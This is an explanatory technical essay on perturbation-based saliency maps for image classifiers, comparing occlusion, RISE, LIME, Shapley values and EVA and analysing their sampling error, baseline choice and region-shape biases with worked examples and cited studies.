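# Sampling error in perturbation-based saliency maps, and exhaustive or verified alternatives

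## What a perturbation-based saliency map measures

A saliency map assigns each pixel or region of an image a score for its importance to one output of a model. Perturbation-based methods estimate these scores by hiding or altering parts of the image, running the model on the altered copies and recording how its output changes. Because they use only inputs and outputs, they work on any image classifier that accepts queries, even if its weights are secret.

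A perturbation-based saliency map is typically meant to show which parts of one image drove a classifier's score for one class. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, describe a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet-50, a widely used image network, also detects a cow. Their map for the class "cow" highlights a black sheep, and they suspect that the training data contained few black sheep. A map like this can lead an engineer to a fault in the data, provided that it reflects what the network responded to and not an artifact of how the map was computed.

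The score is the model output being explained, usually the probability of one class or its logit (the raw value from which the network computes the probability). A cell is a region that the method hides or shows as a unit, either a grid square or a superpixel (a patch of adjoining pixels of similar colour). A mask is a choice of which cells stay visible. The baseline value is what replaces the hidden pixels, such as black, grey, a blur or generated content. The perturbation space is the full set of altered images that a method takes into account, whether or not it tries them all. With k cells there are $2^k$ masks, and Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* that 64 cells already allow more than $10^{19}$. N is the number of masks that a method actually tries.

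*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that any method in this family is defined by three choices, which are how it removes part of the input, which model output it tracks, and how it summarizes the results for each part. The paper classifies 26 published methods by these choices. The four methods below can share the first two choices, which makes the effect of the third easy to see. D is the set of all k cells, S is the set of visible cells, and $u(S)$ is the score when only the cells in S are visible.

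### Four recipes

Occlusion is the oldest and simplest. Zeiler and Fergus used it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to find out whether a classifier really located the object or relied on its surroundings: they covered one portion of the image after another with a grey square and monitored the output. The importance of cell i is

$$a_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\}).$$

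This is the drop in the score when a square hides one cell of an otherwise intact image. Measuring it for every cell takes only k + 1 runs of the model. In practice the square often moves in overlapping steps. In the version that Petsiuk and colleagues ran for comparison, the square was 64 by 64 pixels and moved 8 pixels at a time.

RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, hides many cells at once and at random. It defines importance as

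$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\,[\,u(S) \mid i \in S\,],$$

the mean score over random masks that leave the pixel visible. Since nobody can run all the masks, Petsiuk and colleagues draw N of them and compute

$$\hat a_i = \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{n=1}^{N} u(S_n)\, z_{n,i},$$

where $z_{n,i}$ is 1 if mask n leaves i visible and 0 if it does not, and p is the probability of staying visible.

They start each mask from a 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones, each drawn independently with p = 0.5. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, they enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values smoothly, then cut out a 224 by 224 window at a random offset of up to 32 pixels in each direction. The resulting mask has values between 0 and 1 and dims pixels gradually towards black. They avoid switching each pixel on and off independently because slight changes in pixel values can swing a network's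 output, and because the number of possible masks would rise to 2 to the power of the number of pixels, requiring many more samples.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It splits the image into superpixels, draws random masks over them, and fits a linear regression that predicts the score from which superpixels are visible:

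$$\min_{b_0,\dots,b_k}\ \sum_{n=1}^{N} \pi(S_n)\Big(u(S_n) - b_0 - \sum_{i\in S_n} b_i\Big)^2 + \Omega(b).$$

The coefficient $b_i$ is the importance of superpixel i: roughly, what its presence adds to the score in images near the original. The term $\Omega$ penalises large or numerous coefficients, and the weight $\pi$ makes masks count for more the closer they are to the full image. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, write out the weight that the standard software uses,

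$$\pi(S) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{|S|/k}\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),\qquad \nu = 0.25,$$

so that it depends only on how many cells are visible. The software also departs from the original paper in ways that matter to anyone comparing two LIME maps. Ribeiro and colleagues grey out hidden superpixels and first draw at random how many to keep, whereas the software by default fills each hidden superpixel with its own mean colour and tosses a fair coin for each one.

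Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the cells are the players and the score is the payoff:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\big[u(S\cup\{i\}) - u(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the marginal effect of revealing cell i when the cells in S are already visible. The fraction is the probability that exactly the cells in S come before i in a random order of all the cells, so the Shapley value is the average marginal effect over all orders. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proved that among explanations that add up one number per feature, only the Shapley values have all three of these properties: the numbers sum to the model's output (local accuracy), absent features get zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the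 feature contributes more.

### The same eight scores, four maps

In this example, an image is divided into three cells, which contain a dog's head (A), its body (B) and the grass behind it (C). There are eight possible masks, few enough to try them all. The scores for "dog" in this table are invented.

| Visible cells | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.00 |
| A | 0.60 |
| B | 0.40 |
| C | 0.10 |
| A, B | 0.60 |
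| A, C | 0.80 |
| B, C | 0.70 |
| A, B, C | 0.90 |

Occlusion uses only the last four rows. Hiding the head lowers the score by 0.20, from 0.90 to 0.70. Hiding the body lowers it by 0.10, and hiding the grass lowers it by 0.30.

For RISE with hard-edged cells and p = 0.5, every mask is equally likely. The head's value is the mean of the scores for the four masks that leave A visible, (0.60 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.90)/4 = 0.725. The body gets 0.65 and the grass 0.625.

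The Shapley value of the head (A) is a weighted average of its four marginal effects. A adds 0.60 when it is revealed first, 0.20 after B, 0.70 after C, and 0.20 after both. With three cells, the respective weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which gives 0.417. The same calculation gives 0.267 for the body and 0.217 for the grass, and the three values add up to the full score of 0.90.

LIME's formula gives the full image a weight of 1, each mask with two visible cells 0.76, each mask with one visible cell 0.24, and the empty mask 0.0003. Without the penalty $\Omega$, the best-fitting linear function is 0.15 + 0.32A + 0.19B + 0.27C, where each letter is 1 if that cell is visible and 0 otherwise.

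| Recipe | Head (A) | Body (B) | Grass (C) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | C, A, B |
| RISE | 0.725 | 0.65 | 0.625 | A, B, C |
| LIME | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.27 | A, C, B |
| Shapley | 0.417 | 0.267 | 0.217 | A, B, C |

The four methods give three different rankings, even though every mask was tried and there were no arithmetic errors. Comparing the body with the grass shows why. The body scores 0.30 more than the grass when each is shown alone, but 0.20 less when each is shown with the head. Occlusion uses only the comparison with the head, so it puts the grass ahead by 0.20. LIME gives that comparison about three quarters of the weight, because it gives more weight to masks close to the full image, and still puts the grass ahead by 0.08. Shapley values weight the two comparisons equally and put the body ahead by 0.05. RISE at p = 0.5 also weights them equally,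 though it halves the gap, so it must rank three cells in the same order as Shapley values. With four or more cells, the two rankings can differ.

Three of these recipes are closely related in general, not just in this example. Covert and colleagues show that LIME's regression without the penalty reproduces occlusion if only the full image and the masks with one hidden cell get weight, and that it produces Shapley values under another particular weighting. Lundberg and Lee had found the Shapley weighting earlier, and noted that LIME's own weighting, which they call heuristic, makes it lose local accuracy or consistency. In the example, LIME's linear fit predicts 0.93 for the full image, whose true score is 0.90. If all masks get equal weight, the wide-kernel limit that Garreau and Mardaoui work out, the coefficients become 0.425, 0.275 and 0.225, and the body now ranks above the grass. Changing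 one LIME setting can therefore reverse a ranking for the same image and model.

RISE does not subtract the score without the cell, so a cell with no effect would get the overall mean, here 0.51, instead of zero. Therefore, only the differences between cells within one RISE map are informative.

Real models produce similar disagreements. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. The paper argues that asking which of two such maps is correct is usually ill-posed, since each is right about the quantity it defines. That seems right, but the user then has to know which quantity the task calls for.

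### Average-case and worst-case importance

RISE, LIME and Shapley values measure average-case importance, which is the mean effect of a cell over many perturbations, though each weights the perturbations differently. Occlusion measures only the effect of removing the cell from the full image. EVA (Fel et al.) measures worst-case importance, which is the largest change in the decision that perturbing a cell allows.

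Suppose that the classifier for the three-cell image has only two classes, so that the rival class scores one minus the score for "dog". The margin is the rival's score minus the score of the predicted class, "dog", and the decision changes when the margin is above zero. If every cell may be hidden, the largest margin is 1.0, which occurs when all three are hidden. If the head must stay visible, the lowest attainable score for "dog" is 0.60 and the largest margin is −0.20, so no mask can change the decision. If the body must stay visible instead, the largest margin is +0.20, and for the grass it is +0.80. Keeping the head visible therefore reduces the largest margin by 1.2, compared with 0.8 for the body and 0.2 for the grass. The body and grass are 0.6 apart on this measure, compared with 0.025 under RISE.

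Which definition is better depends on the purpose. Averaging makes sense for finding out what a classifier mostly relies on, as in the sheep photograph. But an average can't rule out that changes in some region can flip a decision, because with 64 cells a single mask that flips it shifts a uniform average by at most about one part in $10^{19}$. With the extreme, however, one unusual combination can determine a cell's importance even if the network behaves sensibly on all the others.

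Random sampling also estimates the mean score more reliably than the worst score. The mean of N random scores approaches the true mean as N grows, and the spread of the scores indicates how close it is. The worst of N random scores shows only that the true worst is at least that bad. Similarly, Fel and colleagues point out that a failed search for adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network) does not prove that none exist.

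### Sampling error and perturbation-choice bias

No one can run a model on every possible mask of a real image. Even the 7 by 7 grid in RISE has $2^{49}$, or about 560 trillion, on-off patterns before any shifting. Petsiuk and colleagues ran 8,000 masks on ResNet-50, so the maps they published are estimates. Sampling error is the difference between a map computed from N masks and the map the same method would give with every possible mask.

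Sampling error can be large when N, the number of masks, is small. Suppose RISE draws four masks for the dog image, and they happen to show the head alone, the body and grass, everything, and the grass alone. The estimator returns 0.75 for the head, 0.80 for the body and 0.85 for the grass. The exact values are 0.725, 0.65 and 0.625, so the estimates reverse the order, partly because the grass happened to be visible in three of the four draws. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge the problem at full scale. They report that their maps are sometimes noisy, especially where objects vary in size, and attribute the noise to sampling.

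Sampling error shrinks as the number of masks grows. For LIME, Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the coefficients (without the penalty) concentrate around a fixed limit. Their theorem is little help in choosing the number of masks, because the number it requires contains a factor of $e^{4/\nu^2}$, about $6\times10^{27}$ at the software's default width. In practice the coefficients settle with far fewer masks, though not always within the number used. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, attribute some uninformative LIME maps to random masks that mostly leave about half the cells visible. Occlusion over a fixed set of cells has no sampling error, because it evaluates every mask in its formula.

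Occlusion can still mislead, and so can the other methods, even when they use all $2^k$ masks. Perturbation-choice bias is the error that comes from the choice of regions, baseline values or mask distribution, and drawing more masks does not remove it. Calling it a bias assumes that the map is meant to show something specific, such as whether the network relies on the grass. If the baseline value resembles the grass, hiding the grass changes almost nothing, and LIME gives it a coefficient near zero even where the network depends on it, as Garreau and Mardaoui observe. The mask distribution can distort the map just as much. If each cell of the dog image stays visible with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, the exact RISE values become 0.861 for the head, 0.850 for the body and 0.865 for the grass, which moves the grass from last place to first.

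Using more samples reduces sampling error but not perturbation-choice bias, and it can make that bias harder to notice. A common check on a saliency map is to recompute it with new random masks and see whether the two maps agree. With enough masks they will, because both runs use the same cells, baseline value and mask distribution, and so have the same bias.

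## Choosing the regions to hide and what replaces them

Perturbation-choice bias is clearest when grey pixels are replaced with grey, because the score cannot change however much the network relies on those pixels being grey. If every pixel of cell i already has the baseline value, then $u(S\cup\{i\}) = u(S)$ for every S, so occlusion and Shapley values both give the cell exactly zero. RISE gives it the overall mean, as it does any cell with no effect. If the dog in the earlier example has a black head and the baseline value is black, the head scores zero under occlusion, although it might score highest with a white baseline. Trying all $2^k$ masks does not help, because every mask leaves that cell black.

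By default, the LIME software fills each hidden superpixel with its own mean colour. A piece of clear sky or white wall barely changes when hidden this way. The fill removes texture but leaves colour in place, so it can also make a region seem unimportant to a network that relies on the region's colour.

RISE multiplies pixels by a mask, and the colour of a fully masked pixel depends on whether this happens before or after preprocessing. A raw pixel multiplied by zero is black. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) point out in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* that RISE applies the mask after preprocessing, which for ResNet-50 subtracts the mean colour of the training images. Zero then represents that mean colour, a mid-grey, so RISE misses mid-grey regions instead of black ones.

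### What the baseline studies found

Much of the early work on baselines concerned gradient-based methods. Integrated gradients, the best known of these, moves in a straight line from a baseline image $x'$ to the real image $x$, averages the gradient of the score f along the way, and multiplies it by the difference between the two images:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

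In integrated gradients, a pixel that equals its baseline value gets zero importance, because the integral is multiplied by the difference between the two. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2019), Kindermans and colleagues added the same constant to every input and adjusted the network so that its outputs stayed identical. Several methods then produced different maps, though the model was in effect the same. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee examined several baselines on image classifiers in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) and set out what each one assumes about a missing pixel. Sarpong and Commey draw on that work in saying that the zero baseline is often pathological, since black pixels are themselves features of an image. Choosing a baseline is also a problem for tabular data, where a comparison of four attribution methods found that no way of choosing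 it was best throughout.

Brunke and colleagues computed RISE maps for ResNet-50 from 16,384 masks each, using five baselines: black, grey, white, the mean colour and a blurred copy of the image. They discarded any image whose maps still differed too much between independent runs. Among the images they kept, changing the baseline changed how many people in a photograph stood out, and moved the emphasis on a bird from its left wing to its feet. Sampling error is unlikely to explain differences that large, since the maps for these images were consistent between runs. The paper illustrates the effect with four images, which are too few to show how often it occurs.

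Blurring a region avoids the need to choose a replacement colour, but it can leave the evidence visible. Brunke and colleagues used a blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels because the weaker blurs in earlier work could leave the class probability well above zero. With their blur, they write, it is approximately zero. But *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) reports that when a blur of the same size was applied to the whole of 2,000 correctly classified images, the average confidence in the class was still 0.32. A region that remains recognisable after blurring will receive too little importance.

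The strength of the blur also affects the map. Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest area whose blurring removes the class. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) found that Meaningful Perturbation's maps became more scattered as the blur radius grew.

### When the network responds to the mask

Image classifiers learn from photographs, which rarely contain grey rectangles, so an image masked with one lies outside the training distribution (the range of images the network learned from). If the classifier's score falls, it may be because the mask hid evidence or because the altered image is unlike the training images. The saliency map attributes the whole drop to the hidden cells in either case.

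Agarwal and Nguyen show how large the second effect can be. In one photograph of a freight car, covering part of the car with a grey patch cut the class probability from 0.83 to 0.39. Greying out random superpixels in the background while the car stayed visible cut it to 0.003. Of 100,000 grey-masked LIME samples from 200 images, the network labelled about a fifth as jigsaw puzzle, maze, or hen-of-the-wood, a fungus with ragged grey layers. When nearly all the masked images score close to zero for the class, LIME's regression has little variation to fit, and the map changes with the random seed.

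The outline of a mask can also add evidence. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may read an oval region revealed on a plain canvas as a balloon. They offer this as an illustration, not a measurement, but an experiment by Agarwal and Nguyen suggests the same effect. They cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in four ways and ran Inception-v3, another image classifier, on the resulting images.

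| Fill for the bird's outline | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Filling a bird's outline with grey leaves its shape visible, which probably explains part of the accuracy gap between grey and generated background. The network still identifies some birds correctly with generated fills, perhaps because the surroundings suggest the species. Noise gives the lowest accuracy, but it also looks least like anything in a photograph. A low score after filling therefore doesn't prove that the fill is neutral, because confusing the network also lowers the score.

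RISE softens the edges of its masks, which makes false outlines less likely but leaves many pixels only partly hidden. In *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, a master's thesis on RISE, Sakowicz (2022) gradually dimmed 50 images to test how much brightness a classifier needs. At 40% of the original brightness, the classifier ranked the correct class first for 90% of the images. Many of the pixels that a soft mask partly hides may therefore still affect the score.

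A more recent proposal corrects the model's outputs instead of changing the masked images. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) measures how far masking shifts a model's predictions across classes overall, calls that shift missingness bias, and removes it with a calibration step. The step needs only the output probabilities, so it suits models whose weights are secret. It addresses the jigsaw-puzzle problem directly, but it can't fix baseline blindness. If hiding a grey cell leaves the image unchanged, the output and its corrected version are unchanged too.

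### Filling the gap with generated content

Agarwal and Nguyen's remedy was an inpainter, a generative model that fills a hole with plausible content. They put one called DeepFill-v1 into three existing methods, changing only the fill. The methods were a sliding patch, LIME, and a simplified version of Meaningful Perturbation.

The masked images became much more ordinary. The predicted labels of the LIME samples spread almost evenly over the classes instead of clustering on jigsaw puzzles and mazes. The class probability changed by 0.04 on average when a 53-pixel sliding patch lay entirely outside the object, compared with 0.09 when the patch was grey, so less false importance appeared around the object.

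The maps improved by less. One of the tests draws a box from the map and compares it with a human-drawn box around the object. With inpainting, the error fell from 41.9% to 39.0% for the sliding patch, from 28.1% to 26.6% for LIME, and from 24.4% to 24.0% for the third method. Boxing the whole image gives an error of 39.7%, which the sliding patch barely beat. The test also works only if the evidence lies on the object, so a correct map would fail it if the network recognised dogs by the grass behind them.

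LIME maps agreed better between random seeds with inpainting than with grey, and sliding-patch maps agreed better between patch sizes on two of three similarity measures, but none of the methods became fully consistent. For images of birds and medium-sized objects, LIME with grey was often more consistent than LIME with inpainting.

An inpainter also makes errors. DeepFill-v1 was good at replacing an object with background, but when Agarwal and Nguyen kept only the bird and had it fill in the background, it added feathers and beaks to the scenery. This matters for any method whose masks hide large parts of the surroundings. Inpainting is also slow. Agarwal and Nguyen report 0.2 seconds per 512 by 512 image on one graphics processor, so filling the 8,000 masks of a RISE map would take about 27 minutes.

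An inpainter may also restore what the mask removed. When the patch covered part of the freight car, the inpainter completed the car, and the probability fell less than it did with grey fill. The smaller drop may be correct if the aim is to test whether these pixels matter compared with other plausible ones. But a region that is easy to guess from its surroundings will then score low even if the network depends on it heavily. With an inpainter, baseline blindness affects predictable regions instead of grey ones.

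### How the shape of the regions marks the map

If a single pixel decides the score, every position of an s by s sliding patch that covers the pixel lowers the score by the same amount, so the map shows an s by s block of equal importance around it. The patch alone determines the block's size and shape. Bansal and colleagues tested this on a photograph of a lit match, and the highlighted area around the flame grew with the patch although the image and network stayed the same. They add that accuracy scores averaged over a dataset do not reveal this sensitivity, so a method can do well on a benchmark even when an individual map depends heavily on the settings used.

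When Sakowicz kept the grid fixed by leaving out RISE's random shift, grid lines appeared in the finished map, even with soft-edged masks. All the masks had their boundaries in the same places, so neighbouring pixels on either side of a line received different values for reasons unrelated to the image.

Boundaries can also cut a piece of evidence in two, which Sakowicz calls feature slicing. He demonstrated it on a photograph of several goldfish, using 1,000 masks over about a dozen cells. Each fish first had its own cell. When he added a boundary through the highest-scoring fish, its importance dropped and another fish scored highest. Neither half alone looked enough like a goldfish, and the two halves were seldom visible together. Someone who saw only the second map would be wrong about which fish the network recognised best.

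His variant of RISE, called VRISE, replaces the squares with Voronoi cells. It scatters points at random over the image, and each cell consists of the pixels closest to one point. VRISE uses many such meshes in place of the random shift. With ResNet-50 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, VRISE slightly improved the deletion score, from 0.099 to 0.092. This score tracks the class probability as the highest-ranked pixels disappear, and lower is better. The share of maps whose peak fell inside the object's box got slightly worse, from 87.3% to 86.0%. With only 16 cells, the irregular shapes helped more, raising that share from 71% to 76% on 200 images. Irregular cells seem useful mainly when the cells are large.

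Random shifts and random meshes both turn a bias into sampling error. A fixed grid cuts the goldfish in the same places in every mask, so drawing more masks doesn't remove the bias. When the boundaries move, some masks cut the fish and others leave it whole, and the average settles as N grows. The cell size is still fixed, so its effect on the map remains.

Superpixels are supposed to avoid slicing through the evidence by following the contours of the image. This works when colour separates the evidence from its surroundings, as with a dog on grass. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested LIME on scanned pages, where that assumption fails. They trained ResNet-50 to sort the pages into 16 types, then explained its decisions on invoices, budgets and forms, replacing hidden regions with black. They compared two standard superpixel algorithms, Quickshift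 and SLIC, with plain grids and with boxes that character-recognition software drew around blocks of text. In this table, agreement is the rank correlation between maps from different random masks. Insertion and deletion measure how the score changes as regions are added or removed in order of importance.

| Regions | Agreement | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
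| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Plain 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Text boxes, background as one region | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes, background in a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Text boxes alone did best on insertion and deletion. They also revealed that the classifier was using identification codes printed on the pages, a known flaw of this dataset. Superpixels often obscured this shortcut, since a superpixel that merges a code with the surrounding paper or splits it cannot show that the whole code matters.

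Telnoff and colleagues conclude that regions that respect the document's structure give more stable maps, but the table does not fully support this. The most stable maps came from a 4 by 4 grid placed without regard to the text. Agreement fell as the background grid became finer, so much of the stability may come from having fewer regions. When LIME could black out all the paper between the text blocks as a single region, the insertion score fell from 0.76 to 0.18. The background may contain real evidence, such as margins and ruled lines, but a page with a black background is also unlike any scan in the training data.

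### What this evidence means for full coverage

In their opening argument for EVA, Fel and colleagues write that the choice of perturbation space "undoubtedly biases the results", cite four works from the baseline literature, and propose covering a perturbation space completely. Three of the four are described above (Kindermans and colleagues, Sturmfels and colleagues, and the study on tabular data). The fourth, by Hsieh and colleagues, replaces fixed baselines with small adversarial changes. None of them shows that earlier methods drew too few samples. Integrated gradients, for example, assigns no importance to pixels that match its baseline, even though it draws no masks.

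Full coverage alone therefore doesn't answer these studies. If black is the wrong replacement, a method that covers all $10^{19}$ black-masked versions of a 64-cell image still returns the wrong map, even with no sampling error. Fel and colleagues separately argue that LIME can try only a tiny fraction of those versions. They are right, but that doesn't show how much the limited sampling degrades the maps.

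EVA avoids the grey-on-grey problem because it has no baseline value. It allows each pixel to change by up to a fixed amount ε in any direction, so a grey pixel can become lighter or darker. This benefit comes from the different perturbation space, not from covering that space completely. Fel and colleagues describe earlier methods that used adversarial attacks to deal with the baseline issue without complete coverage.

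The new space also requires choosing ε and a grid. Fel and colleagues set ε to 0.5 for handwritten digits and small photographs and to 5 for ImageNet, and divided every image into a 12 by 12 grid. A small ε is not enough to remove an object, but a large one allows images that no camera would produce, and any one of these could determine a worst-case score. The grid can also split a feature, as a RISE grid can.

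### Choosing a perturbation

A constant colour takes little compute and is easy for others to reproduce, so it is a reasonable first choice. However, it cannot show the importance of pixels that already match it, because covering them changes nothing. Computing the map once with black and once with white helps find these pixels, since no pixel can match both. A cell that matters under only one of the two colours needs a closer look before anyone calls it unimportant.

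Blur makes sense when sharp outlines are the main concern. Running the model once on the fully blurred image shows whether the blur is strong enough, because the class score should then be close to zero. Inpainting is worth the extra effort when the question is about whole objects in natural scenes and a generator trained on similar images exists. With any fill, it helps to check the labels that the model gives the masked images. If many of them get the same few unrelated labels, the model is responding to the masks. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that rankings under the deletion test also depend on the baseline, so choosing the fill with the best deletion score can be misleading.

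Knowledge of the domain is the best guide to choosing regions. Text boxes suit documents because the evidence comes in blocks of text, and superpixels suit photographs in which objects differ in colour from their surroundings. When the form of the evidence is unknown, squares with random shifts are safer because they don't depend on any particular boundary.

Small cells locate a feature more precisely than large ones, but they rarely hide all of it at once, as large cells can, and they need many more masks. In Sakowicz's experience with RISE, grids with fewer than 6 cells per side converge quickly but give coarse maps, while those with more than 12 give noisy maps unless one draws over 10,000 masks.

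## Errors from drawing only some of the masks

Suppose that a network returns the same score c for every masked version of an image. No cell matters, so the exact RISE map is flat, with the value c everywhere. A map computed from N random masks will still have lighter and darker cells, because some cells happen to be visible more often than others. If $K_i$ is the number of masks that leave cell i visible, RISE's estimator reduces to

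$$\hat a_i = \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{n=1}^{N} c\,z_{n,i} = \frac{c\,K_i}{pN}.$$

The sum contains $K_i$ scores, but the estimator divides it by pN, which is how often the cell should be visible on average. $K_i$ has a binomial distribution with variance $p(1-p)N$, so the standard deviation of the cell's value is

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}},$$

or $c/\sqrt N$ at p = 0.5. With c = 0.5 and 4,000 masks, that is 0.008.

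This noise is large compared with the effects that a map should reveal. A cell whose presence raises the score by 0.02 on average stands out from the overall mean by only 0.01, because half of the masks behind that mean already show the cell. That difference is barely larger than one standard deviation of the noise, and it would take 22,500 masks to make it three standard deviations. Across the 49 cells of a RISE grid, noise of this size alone typically puts the highest value about 0.035 above the lowest. If the plotting software stretches the colours from the lowest value to the highest, a map with no true differences between cells will appear to show some.

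When the scores do vary from mask to mask, the variance has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat a_i) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{\sigma_i^2}{p} + \frac{1-p}{p}\,a_i^2\right].$$

Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the score among the masks that leave cell i visible. The first term is the ordinary error of an average. The second comes from dividing by pN instead of $K_i$, and it depends on how high the scores are, not on how much they differ. A network that stays confident under masking therefore gives a noisier RISE map, even though probably no single cell matters much to its score.

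In the three-cell dog image, the second term accounts for 94% of the variance of the head's value. It takes about 240 random masks to put the head two standard deviations above the grass, although only eight different masks exist. Separating the body from the grass takes about 3,700, because their values are closer together. Dividing by $K_i$ helps only with the second term. In the four-mask draw described earlier, it would have lowered the grass from 0.85 to 0.57 and correctly ranked it last. The body would still have ranked above the head, because the masks that happened to show the body had high scores.

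These formulas are for hard-edged cells, but RISE's masks have soft edges. According to Covert and colleagues, the estimator then approaches an average of the scores, weighted by how visible each mask leaves the pixel. Soft edges make a pixel's visibility vary less from mask to mask. If the random shift is equally likely to place the pixel anywhere between grid points, the noise from a constant score drops to about two thirds of $c/\sqrt N$. However, if the score rises in proportion to the brightness of one pixel, the signal from that pixel drops to about four ninths of its hard-edged value. Soft edges therefore make the map smoother without making small features easier to detect.

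### Why large objects give noisier maps

Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number of masks empirically for each image classifier, using 4,000 for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. Doubling the number of masks reduces the standard deviation by only 29%, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of masks. As expected, *GeoXplain* (2026), which applies RISE to weather models, found that independent mask draws agreed better when each draw contained more masks.

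In two of the failure cases in the RISE paper's appendix, the map picks out important features, but noise remains across the background, partly because of the sampling. Petsiuk and colleagues do not explain why objects of varying size make such noise more likely.

In a simple model that may explain this, the score is 1 when all m cells of an object are visible and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.5, a random mask shows all of them with probability $2^{-m}$. The exact RISE value is $2^{-(m-1)}$ for an object cell and $2^{-m}$ for a background cell, a gap of $2^{-m}$. The estimated gap has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2^{1-m}/N}$, which shrinks more slowly than the gap as m grows. The gap is two standard deviations wide when N is about $2^{m+3}$.

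| Cells that must all be visible | Masks that show the object | Masks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 128 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 2,048 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 8,192 |
| 12 | 0.02% | 32,768 |

Real networks can usually recognise an object with part of it missing, so these numbers are too pessimistic for most photographs. But larger objects should still need more masks. An object that fits in one or two cells needs few, while one that covers a fifth of a 7 by 7 grid might need all 8,000. No single N suits both, even though both may appear in the same photograph.

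Under the same model, smaller cells require many more masks. Halving the side of each cell means that a feature that covered two cells now covers eight, which raises the number of masks needed 64-fold.

Very large cells can also waste masks, as Sakowicz points out. A mask that hides every cell, or none, contains no information about which cells matter. This practically never happens with 49 cells and p = 0.5, but with a 4 by 4 grid and p = 0.1, nearly a fifth of all masks hide the entire image.

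RISE's published accuracy scores are averages over many images, so they don't show how noisy a single map is. Petsiuk and colleagues ran the method three times with new masks, and the deletion score for ResNet-50 was 0.1076 with a standard deviation of 0.0005. They found similarly steady scores for how often the map's peak fell on the object, and they take this stability as a sign that the method is robust to the randomness of the masks. That is fair for comparisons between methods, but errors in individual maps largely cancel in the average. If the errors are independent across ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, a standard deviation of 0.0005 in the average is compatible with one of about 0.11 for a single image, which is as large as the average deletion score.

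### LIME's masks are rarely near the image

By default, LIME hides each of the k superpixels with probability 1/2, so the number hidden follows a binomial distribution centred on k/2. Rashid and colleagues show that once k exceeds a few dozen, almost no masks fall in the neighbourhood of the image, which the regression is supposed to describe. The table gives the chance that a random mask hides at most a tenth of the superpixels, and the fewest superpixels hidden by any mask in a typical run of 1,000, the software's default.

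| Superpixels | Chance of hiding at most 10% | Fewest hidden in 1,000 masks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1% | 0 |
| 20 | 0.02% | 3 |
| 50 | 2 in a billion | 14 |
| 100 | 2 in $10^{17}$ | 34 |

With 10 superpixels, about 11 of the 1,000 masks hide at most one of them. With 50, none of the drawn masks will leave the image close to the original. Fifty is not a high number. Rashid and colleagues write that an image needs tens or even a few hundred superpixels for their outlines to follow the borders of objects.

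LIME's weight $\pi$ cannot make up for this, because it only reweights masks the software has drawn. It is also fairly weak at the default width. A mask that hides 5 of 50 superpixels gets a weight of 0.98 and one that hides 25 gets 0.50, and this twofold difference is far too small to offset odds of two in a billion.

Suppose a network recognises an animal only if at least 40 of the image's 50 superpixels are visible, including the face, which is one superpixel. Starting from the original image, hiding the face lowers the score from 1 to 0, and hiding any other single superpixel changes nothing. Occlusion would therefore give the face an importance of 1 and every other superpixel 0. But only about one random mask in 100,000 gets a score above zero. In about 99 runs out of 100, all 1,000 drawn masks score zero and the regression has nothing to fit.

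Rashid and colleagues found a milder version of this in a photograph that ResNet-50 classifies as a hyena with a probability of 99.46%. They divided it into 50, 100, 150 and 200 superpixels, drew 1,000 masks each time and averaged over ten runs. With 50 superpixels, the scores varied enough for LIME to highlight part of the image. As the number of superpixels grew, the scores varied less, the coefficients became very small, and the map became nearly uniform.

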